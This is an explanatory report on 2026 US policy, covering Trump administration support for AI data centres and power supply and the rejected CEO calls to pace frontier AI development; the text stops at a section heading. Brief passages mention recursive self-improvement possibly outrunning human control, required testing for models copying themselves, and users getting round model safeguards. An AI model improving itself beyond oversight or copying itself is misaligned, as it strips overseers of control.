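# US federal support for AI infrastructure and calls to slow AI development under the Trump administration

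## What is the disagreement about?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies called for slower development of their most capable systems, and President Donald Trump rejected their call. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models improve. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump replied on Sunday that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and on Monday he called the warnings a hoax.

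By then his administration had spent twenty months pushing to build data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI) faster and to loosen the rules on companies that develop AI. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes this as a single doctrine of building faster, regulating less and beating China, applied to both models and data centres. Treating models and data centres as one issue makes the September dispute look simpler than it is.

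### Models and computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one when better models appear.

To train a model, developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed in text and other data, and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Later, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference. When a user types a question, the parameters stay fixed and the computer generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time.

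Training and inference both require an enormous amount of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for each fragment of an answer. Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments of data would therefore take roughly 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Each fragment of an answer would take 2 × 10¹², so inference would use as much computing as training once the model had produced about 60 trillion fragments. This training estimate leaves out the later trial-and-error rounds, which can add a lot. Computing power therefore limits both how large a model a company can train and how many people can use it afterwards, and many of the same chips can do either job.

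Computing power also limits AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. This takes computing power both to run the AI agents that write code and plan experiments and to carry out the experiments, which are often small training runs. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September he believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Amodei can see inside one of these companies, but most of the people who have to judge his account can't.

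### Three questions that people run together

People disagree about how fast companies should build data centres, with arguments over land, water, electricity and who pays for new power lines. Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*, reported on 18 November that a push to pause data-centre development was gaining traction, and that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed. Much of the unease is unrelated to fears of losing control of AI. Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, found state regulators, consumer advocates and members of both parties worried that large data centres would shift their grid costs onto other customers.

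Amodei wrote about how fast models should become more capable. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while training and technical progress continue. Altman uses the word the same way. He expects progress to stay rapid but thinks it should be slower than it could be, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). A pause, by contrast, would halt the training of more capable models for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause, along with a ban on superintelligence (AI that would far surpass people at nearly everything) and prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

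People disagree about whether the developer, its competitors, outside inspectors or a government agency should decide what is safe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf accepted Amodei's point that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to leaving the industry to police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote in a post quoted in NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) that he would support the companies if they chose to slow down, and that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. Karpf and Sacks could therefore both accept slower frontier development and still disagree about nearly everything a law on the subject would contain.

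Sacks is right that no law compels a company to develop AI at full speed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, make the same point but add that competition has driven much of the progress and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading towards very large stock-market listings. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not, which is why the companies' proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on government.

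A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answer to the others. Somebody may want data centres built quickly, because hospitals and offices need to run existing models, and also want the next frontier model to wait until testing is finished. A resident who fights a data centre over her electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. Party affiliation does not reliably predict people's answers either. Basu reports that, after reading Amodei's warning, Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said development must slow so that government can catch up. He could hold that view and either support or oppose data centre construction.

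The one real connection between federal support for AI infrastructure and the pace of AI development is that chips that serve users can often train models too, so every new data centre makes faster training possible. How likely that is depends on how its owners use it and what the law allows.

### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can take effect at once, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI oversight. An executive order cannot create a new legal duty for private companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952, when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, that a president's power has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Trump's own order of June 2026 on new AI models let companies decide whether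 to have the government review them, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

Agencies can often go further, because Congress has given them powers by law. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent agency that regulates electricity transmission between states, acted on how very large power users connect to the grid, and the Department of Energy (2026) applauded the action. The Constitution also gives Congress control of federal land, but Congress has passed laws that let departments lease sites, so a president can tell them to offer some for data centres. States and local governments control zoning on private land.

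In June 2026 the administration used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks over fears that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that it relied on export-control law because there was no law specifically on AI safety. Export controls are an awkward fit because Congress wrote them to govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and they contain no general test of when a model is safe enough to release.

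General and lasting measures need Congress. These include a requirement that every frontier developer test its models, criminal penalties for those that refuse, money for a new inspectorate, and preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. A secure exemption from antitrust law also needs Congress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution, and Amodei asked Washington for a waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Justice Department could promise not to sue them, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still do so.

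Patel reports that in the same week of July 2026, the White House expanded a pledge by companies to protect other customers from data centres' power costs, and Congress moved to write such protections into law.

The president can veto a bill passed by Congress, and only a two-thirds vote in both houses can override the veto. A president can do a good deal alone to speed up AI development, and can sometimes block a particular model, but a lasting slowdown across the industry needs either legislation or the companies' consent. In the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, the White House sought the companies' consent to something more modest than a slowdown.

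### The people involved

Trump's AI staff have changed a good deal since his second term began on 20 January 2025. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, started as the White House "AI czar". By September 2026 he had left that job and was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises but cannot make rules. The White House named the council's first members on 25 March in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios in March 2025 as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's in-house science office. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was leaving by June 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

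In practice, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, coordinated the departments on AI for eight months. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* already refers to her as the "then–Chief of Staff". "The administration's view" of AI safety is the view of a group whose members keep changing, under a president whose own view has changed much less.

Chris Wright, the energy secretary since February 2025, handles the power supply. Heatmap's *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with him shows that he still held the post on 25 September 2026. His tone towards opponents is milder than Trump's. Combs (2026) reports in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics* that Wright told an Amazon cloud-computing conference he hoped to win opponents' hearts and minds.

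Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, was the central figure in Congress during the September dispute. He has been Speaker of the House since October 2023 and keeps the post until a new Congress meets in January 2027. The Speaker has great influence over which bills reach a vote. Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI, saying it would let China overtake the United States, and proposed a summit of the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the big AI companies.

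Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman is still OpenAI's chief executive. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, a change Google announced on 5 August 2026. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the change to delayed models and a series of departures. Musk runs his AI company, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, as chief executive of SpaceX.

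Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips. He wants no new laws and thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident in its product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposes a coordinated slowdown. Trump made his remark about a hoax during a live telephone call with Huang on stage in Los Angeles.

All of these executives have a financial stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers build more, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Altman put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027, citing safety. Self-interest is a reason to check what these executives say about risk, but it cannot settle whether they are right.

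### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's directive on AI oversight and orders a plan to sustain American dominance in AI.
- July 2025: The administration publishes America's AI Action Plan, a blueprint for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny.
- 25 March 2026: The White House names the first members of the president's science and technology council.
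- June 2026: Trump signs an order that leaves government review of new models to the companies' choice.
- June 2026: The administration uses export controls to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks.
- July 2026: In an open letter, 1,134 employees of AI companies ask the government to build the means to pace development.
- July 2026: The White House expands its pledge on data centres' power costs.
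- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree.
- 13–14 September 2026: Trump rejects the call.
- 29 September 2026: Companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation.

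## How is the government speeding up data centres and power supply?

A large AI campus can use as much electricity as a big city. One that draws a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about as much as 830,000 American homes, which use roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours each on average.

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, expects data centres worldwide to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, up from about 485 TWh in 2025, according to a projection it published in November 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A campus drawing one gigawatt constantly would use 1.8% of the 2025 total in a year, and the projected increase equals the use of about 59 such campuses. The agency also counted 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*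 (Morales, 2026), which identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck. Those sites would use at most 438 TWh a year, because few sites run at full power all the time and developers will not finish everything they have planned.

A data centre developer needs a site, permits, generating capacity and a grid connection. The Trump administration has worked on all four since January 2025. Most of the money is private, and the government has mainly granted permission, provided land and put pressure on regulators.

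### Stargate, the Action Plan and the permit order

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate with Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank. The venture planned to spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. The investors were private, and construction was already under way at the first site, in Abilene, Texas. Trump offered help with permits and electricity, but the announcement itself removed no obstacles. By September 2025 the partners had named five more American sites and put their planned capacity at nearly seven gigawatts, though the government was responsible for very little of that.

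America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, went further. Its infrastructure part covered permits, the grid, chip factories and the training of electricians and other trades. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) says the plan was meant to clear energy bottlenecks by streamlining permits, expanding the grid and adding domestic supply. A plan gives agencies no new powers. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that Trump signed an order on data-centre permits the day the plan was released, to carry out its infrastructure part.

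The order, published as the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also covers the things they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chips. A project qualifies on any one of four grounds:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
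- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order covers only data centres above 100 megawatts, and that size alone qualifies them. The other grounds matter mostly for suppliers, such as a turbine factory.

The order mainly targets environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency has to study the environmental effects before it takes a major action, such as granting a permit, leasing land or financing a project. A full study often takes two years or more. Trump told agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which let them skip the detailed study for kinds of work that normally do little harm. He also told them to presume that loans and other federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost do not give the government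 enough control to trigger a review.

The order also requires wildlife officials to assess ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project. Under the order, a federal permitting council can publish a timetable for each project and hold agencies to it. The Army Corps of Engineers, which controls building in wetlands, had to consider a standing permit for data centres. In January 2026, the Corps added data centres to an existing permit for commercial developments that fill no more than half an acre.

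The order also promises loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. It has no budget of its own because only Congress can provide one, so the Commerce Department has to use existing money and programmes.

The order doesn't help the one-gigawatt campus a great deal if it stands on private farmland with no wetlands or protected species, because the county decides on zoning and a state agency usually issues the air permit for its backup generators. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees federal pollution law, launched a map that shows developers which federal, state, tribal or local body issues each environmental permit at a given spot, according to EPA (2026). The need for such a map suggests that Washington runs little of the process. The order matters more for a long gas pipeline or a campus on federal land.

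### Federal sites

The government is also offering federal land for data centres. It can provide thousands of acres under a single owner, sometimes with heavy transmission lines already in place, and county zoning boards have much less say over this land. In April 2025 the Energy Department asked companies how they would build AI infrastructure on its land. In July it chose four sites with a history in nuclear research, weapons or fuel: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force later offered land on five bases.

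The largest scheme is at a fifth Energy Department site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. In March 2026 the department, a SoftBank subsidiary and the utility AEP Ohio announced plans for a campus of up to ten gigawatts, with about nine gigawatts of new gas-fired generation to supply it. If the developers finish the campus and run it at full power all year, it would use 87.6 TWh, about 17% of the worldwide increase that the International Energy Agency projects.

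Biden signed an order in his last week in office that offered federal sites for AI data centres if developers supplied clean power for them. Trump revoked it in the July 2025 permit order, which kept the land offer but dropped the clean power requirement.

A federal lease is a federal action, so a campus on one of these sites faces an environmental review that a campus on private land might avoid. The new exclusions could save the most time on these sites.

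### Old plants, new reactors

On his first day in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency. The declaration let agencies use emergency procedures to approve energy projects, and the Interior Department cut its target for completing a full environmental impact statement to about 28 days. Fifteen states sued, arguing that there was no emergency because the country was producing record amounts of oil and gas. Faster approval does not shorten other delays, such as the years-long wait for delivery of large gas turbines.

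Wright has acted more directly to stop old plants from closing. In an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to keep running for up to 90 days, and renew the order. In May 2025, he ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open eight days before it was due to shut, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. By the end of 2025, he had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

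Campbell can produce about 1.4 gigawatts, more than the example campus needs. Its owner put the net cost of keeping it open at about $80 million by the end of September 2025, and federal regulators let it spread that cost over customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups went to court, arguing that the grid operator had already planned for the closure and had enough supply. Wright bases his case partly on a July 2025 Energy Department study, which projected that outages could become a hundred times more common by 2030 if plants closed on schedule. The study included only new plants that were already close to certain, so its projection is closer to a bad-case scenario than a forecast.

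In May 2025 Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rule on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. He also told the Energy Department to get three test reactors to a sustained chain reaction by 4 July 2026, outside the usual licensing process. Licensing and construction both cause delays. The last two large reactors to open in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than a decade to build. Reopening closed reactors is quicker. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its output.

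The biggest plan for new power plants is for the region run by PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In January 2026 the White House agreed with governors there to bring in more than $15 billion of new generation. Data centres would pay for the plants whether or not they used the electricity. The EPA calls this the largest development of power plants in American history, though that refers to expected construction rather than completed plants. PJM has also created a faster process for large plants and will consider up to 10 requests a year under it, according to PJM (2026).

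### The objection about wind and solar

The administration has hindered wind and solar power while supporting gas, coal and nuclear. It froze federal wind permits, until a judge threw out the freeze in December 2025, and required the interior secretary's office to sign off on many routine approvals for wind and solar projects. Congress, with Trump's support, ended wind and solar tax credits early. Critics say these policies make no sense during a power shortage. Solar panels and batteries made up nearly four fifths of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2026, and both can be built faster than a gas plant or a reactor.

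Officials reply that a grid has to meet demand even in its worst hour, perhaps on a windless winter evening, and that only plants that operators can switch on at will can guarantee this. Data centres strengthen this argument because their demand hardly varies over the day or year, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) reports. One gigawatt of solar panels in a sunny place produces about 2.2 TWh a year, so four gigawatts would match the campus's yearly use but supply nothing at midnight. PJM counts solar at only around a tenth of its rated output when it checks whether it can meet peak demand.

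Still, the reliability argument supports keeping enough dependable plants, not blocking other supply. PJM counts offshore wind at well over half of its rated output because the wind blows hard in winter, when the grid is under most strain. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on a 2.6-gigawatt wind farm off Virginia, close to the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM told the court that it was counting on the project, and a judge let work resume in January. Solar power isn't reliable, but it is still useful because gas plants burn less fuel while it runs.

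### How a campus connects to the grid

Interconnection is the process by which engineers work out whether the grid can serve a new user or power plant, what equipment they have to add, and who will pay for it. In PJM's region, a new data centre goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility. PJM (2025) told federal regulators that distribution companies and the owners of transmission lines run this part of the process.
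2. The utility adds the campus to its forecast of future demand and sends the forecast to PJM, which uses it to plan new lines and buy capacity.
3. The utility asks PJM for transmission service for the campus, or gives notice of the new demand under an agreement it already has.
4. Engineers run a computer model of the grid with the campus on it. They take out one line or generator at a time and check whether the remaining equipment overloads.
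5. Where it does, they design upgrades and estimate the cost, and the parties sign agreements about paying.
6. Crews build the substations, transformers and lines, and the campus switches on, usually in stages.

A new power plant goes through a separate queue, with up to three rounds of study. So a developer who wants to build a data centre and a plant to power it has had to go through two processes, even where building them side by side would need fewer new power lines.

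The forecast in the second step is less reliable than it looks, because a developer can apply in several places for a data centre it means to build only once. PJM has no queue for large users and relies on what utilities submit, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Utilities now have to ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and PJM wants firm commitments before it counts demand in the near-term years. PJM forecasts that peak demand will rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres.

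### What became of Wright's request

In October 2025 Wright used the energy secretary's power to put proposals before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), calling for standard national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the grid. According to FERC's summary, he asked whether users who agree to cut back when power is short could get through their connection studies faster, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large users should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

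On 18 June 2026 the commission acted, but it did not write the national rule. It sent a separate order to each grid operator under its jurisdiction, six in all, National Law Review reports. (Texas runs most of its grid outside the commission's reach.) In the order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commissioners found that PJM's rules appeared unfair or unreasonable because they lacked:

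- a clear application and study process for large users;
- enough openness about the cost of upgrades, and a standard agreement for recovering it;
- a service for users who are willing to cut back;
- terms for power plants built close to a large user.

PJM had 60 days to defend its rules or propose better ones. The commissioners also raised the threshold to 50 megawatts.

The commission issued separate orders instead of the national rule Wright asked for because a national rule would have invited a long court fight over where federal authority ends. Under the Federal Power Act, Washington regulates transmission between states and wholesale electricity, while states regulate sales to final customers, and connecting a data centre involves both. Laura Swett, who chairs the commission, presented the separate orders as legally durable and suited to each region, according to the law firm Holland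 & Knight (2026). *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), from the law firm Willkie, takes a similar view and compares the orders to earlier proceedings that produced workable terms with less litigation.

The results by December 2026 are mixed. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central United States, already had a working model. In January FERC approved the pool's special study process for large users, which requires deposits of $100,000 or more to discourage speculative requests, and a quick route for power plants no more than two substations away from the user they serve. In June, shortly before the six orders, FERC approved a conditional service there that lets a data centre connect before the upgrades are finished and draw power when the grid has some to spare, for up to seven years.

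Conditional service suits a campus that can occasionally cut its power use. If the one-gigawatt campus switched off for 100 hours in a year, it would lose 0.1 TWh, just over 1% of its electricity, but it might open years sooner. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%.

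FERC was pressing PJM to act on large users, but on 9 October 2026 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to do so. The plan would have let PJM cut off large users that had not brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commissioners found the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory.

On 16 November the grid operators filed new proposals, several of which dealt with flexible users and with data centres that supply their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study power plants and large users together and to cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one. It would also require financial commitments earlier, to weed out speculative projects. PJM wants a ruling within 120 days, by mid-March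 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*).

John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large electricity users, calls the plan a "mega queue" in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026). He argues that it will slow both new generation and customer connections. His concern is plausible because, in a joint study, a power plant that drops out can change the results for every data centre near it, and engineers may have to run the model again. PJM says fewer projects will drop out because its entry requirements are stricter. Nobody can test either claim until the first round has run.

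If the campus applies in PJM's region once the new rules are in force, it might get its study results a year earlier than under the old process. It would still need transformers, enough generation for the region as a whole, and perhaps a new high-voltage line across several counties. PJM concedes that study time is the part of the wait its planners can influence. If the line takes five years, faster studies might cut the campus's total wait from seven years to six, which would help but not greatly improve its prospects.

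Adding data centres quickly also carries risks for the grid. On 22 July 2026, a routine grid disturbance led data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own generators at once, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). A grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, so suddenly losing the demand of almost four large campuses disturbs voltage and frequency over a wide area. Operators safely handled the event, the largest of its kind in PJM's history. PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through ordinary disturbances.

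### How the costs reach household bills

A household's electricity bill covers the power, the local wires, the long-distance lines and, in many regions, a charge for capacity. Data centres can raise several of these costs.

The grid operator PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce, and it also holds an auction to buy capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand is high. Every winning plant gets the same price, set by the last one needed. When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises on all the capacity PJM buys, roughly 135,000 megawatts, and not only on the part that serves new users. An increase of $100 per megawatt-day therefore costs customers about $4.9 billion a year. A one-gigawatt campus would pay about $37 million of that, and other customers would pay the rest.

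PJM's auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next, then reached a cap of around $330 in the two auctions after that. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets, recalculated the three expensive auctions without existing or planned data centres and found that they accounted for $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total cost, or 49%. The true share could be lower, because the calculation holds the supply of power plants fixed, and some owners might have closed plants earlier without data centres. Some of the data centre demand was also only forecast, and households pay for it even if nobody builds those data centres.

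However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, and the consultancy Brattle compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so extra sales spread it over more units.

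Both findings can be right, as the example of a hypothetical utility shows. It has $2 billion a year in fixed grid costs and sells 40 TWh a year, so it charges 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. The campus adds 8.76 TWh of annual sales. If the upgrades for it cost $200 million a year, the charge falls to about 4.5 cents. If they cost $600 million a year, it rises to about 5.3 cents. At $438 million, it stays at 5 cents. If the utility spends the $200 million a year but the campus never opens, the other customers pay 5.5 cents.

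The Berkeley study covers a period when many states had spare capacity, and most of that period was before the AI boom. The market monitor's finding is a better guide for households in PJM's region in 2026, because PJM's auctions show what happens when spare capacity runs out. The Berkeley result may still hold in states with plenty of power and power lines.

PJM spreads part of the cost of major transmission lines over its whole region, so people in Ohio can end up paying for lines that Virginia's data centres made necessary. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's territory, mostly in Virginia and mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

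### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump's main measure to address electricity bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which he announced in his State of the Union address in February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March. They promised to build, bring or buy new power for their data centres, to pay for the grid upgrades they need, and to pay for the power whether or not they use it. They also promised to hire locally and to make backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

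In July the White House widened the pledge to 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 Republican governors, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Democratic governors said the White House had not approached them, according to Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026). In September Trump went further, saying the companies would make "massive contributions" to the places that host them, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

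The pledge is not binding. Trump also signed a proclamation making the commitments national policy, but it gives regulators and households no way to enforce them. Guillén found that energy experts doubted the pledge would do much for consumers. Even a company that keeps its word can raise other people's bills for a while. If its one-gigawatt campus opens in 2028 and the plant it paid for opens in 2031, the region is a gigawatt short for three years, and everyone pays the higher capacity price.

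The pledge still has some value, because a public promise makes it awkward for Microsoft or Google to fight a state regulator who wants to put the same terms in a binding contract. In July 2025, for example, Ohio's regulators made new data centres in AEP Ohio's territory pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. On those terms, the one-gigawatt campus would pay for 850 megawatts even if it used 300. The utility's list of requests then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many applicants had not been serious.

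Federal regulators could extend some of these protections more widely. FERC's June order asks PJM for a standard agreement that would make large users cover the cost of upgrades. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order doesn't settle how PJM divides the cost of wider network upgrades. Under its November plan, PJM would show states what each data centre's upgrades cost and leave the billing to the states.

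The Energy Department has also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to help protect ratepayers from the costs of supplying large electricity users. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes the department's request, a rare filing made in October 2026. The department wanted PJM, the grid operator, to track whether each project opens, shrinks or disappears, so that the customers who create the need for new power plants pay for them. That would be hard to do with a voluntary promise alone.

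## Which rules on AI developers has it removed or blocked?

Trump has tried to protect electricity customers mostly by asking companies for promises. On AI models, he first removed an existing requirement on companies and has since tried to stop states from imposing their own.

### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023. To bind private companies, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), he told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report:

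- any training run under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the parameters of a trained model) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, exploit software flaws, influence real events or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

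The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless Commerce chose another threshold. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would barely have qualified. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The duty also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days. GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by outside estimates, so the duty applied mainly to models that did not exist yet.

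This reporting duty did not let officials stop a training run or delay a release, even if a company reported alarming test results. Commerce demanded its first reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### What ended and what survived

Trump rescinded Biden's order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made American dominance in AI official policy, gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and put no duties on developers. Officials also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood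 in the way of the new policy. Where that took time, agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

The reporting duty ended, but much else stayed in place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept publishing voluntary guidance on AI risk, and the government's AI testing body continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House rewrote two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI, but kept extra checks for uses that seriously affect people.

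In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped another Biden rule, days before companies had to comply with it. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models to many countries.

In June 2026, Trump introduced a voluntary model review, which CIO Dive calls a striking about-face because he had dismissed Biden's requirement as too burdensome.

### Vance's speech and the Action Plan

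Vice President J. D. Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The speech changed no law, but it showed American agencies and foreign governments what to expect from the administration.

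The law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), lists deregulation among the main tools of the July 2025 Action Plan, along with permits, government purchasing and export controls. The plan directed officials to ask businesses which federal rules held AI back and to repeal or revise those rules. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to review its past AI cases. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a settlement with Rytr, a company it had accused of offering a writing tool that could mass-produce fake customer reviews.

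The plan supports some safety work. It called for a federal research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, better ways to evaluate models, and CAISI testing of frontier models for national security risks. It also directed federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. No rule requires frontier developers to use any of the research the plan pays for.

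In the plan, the administration asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. By the end of 2025, it was targeting state laws much more directly.

### What California and New York require

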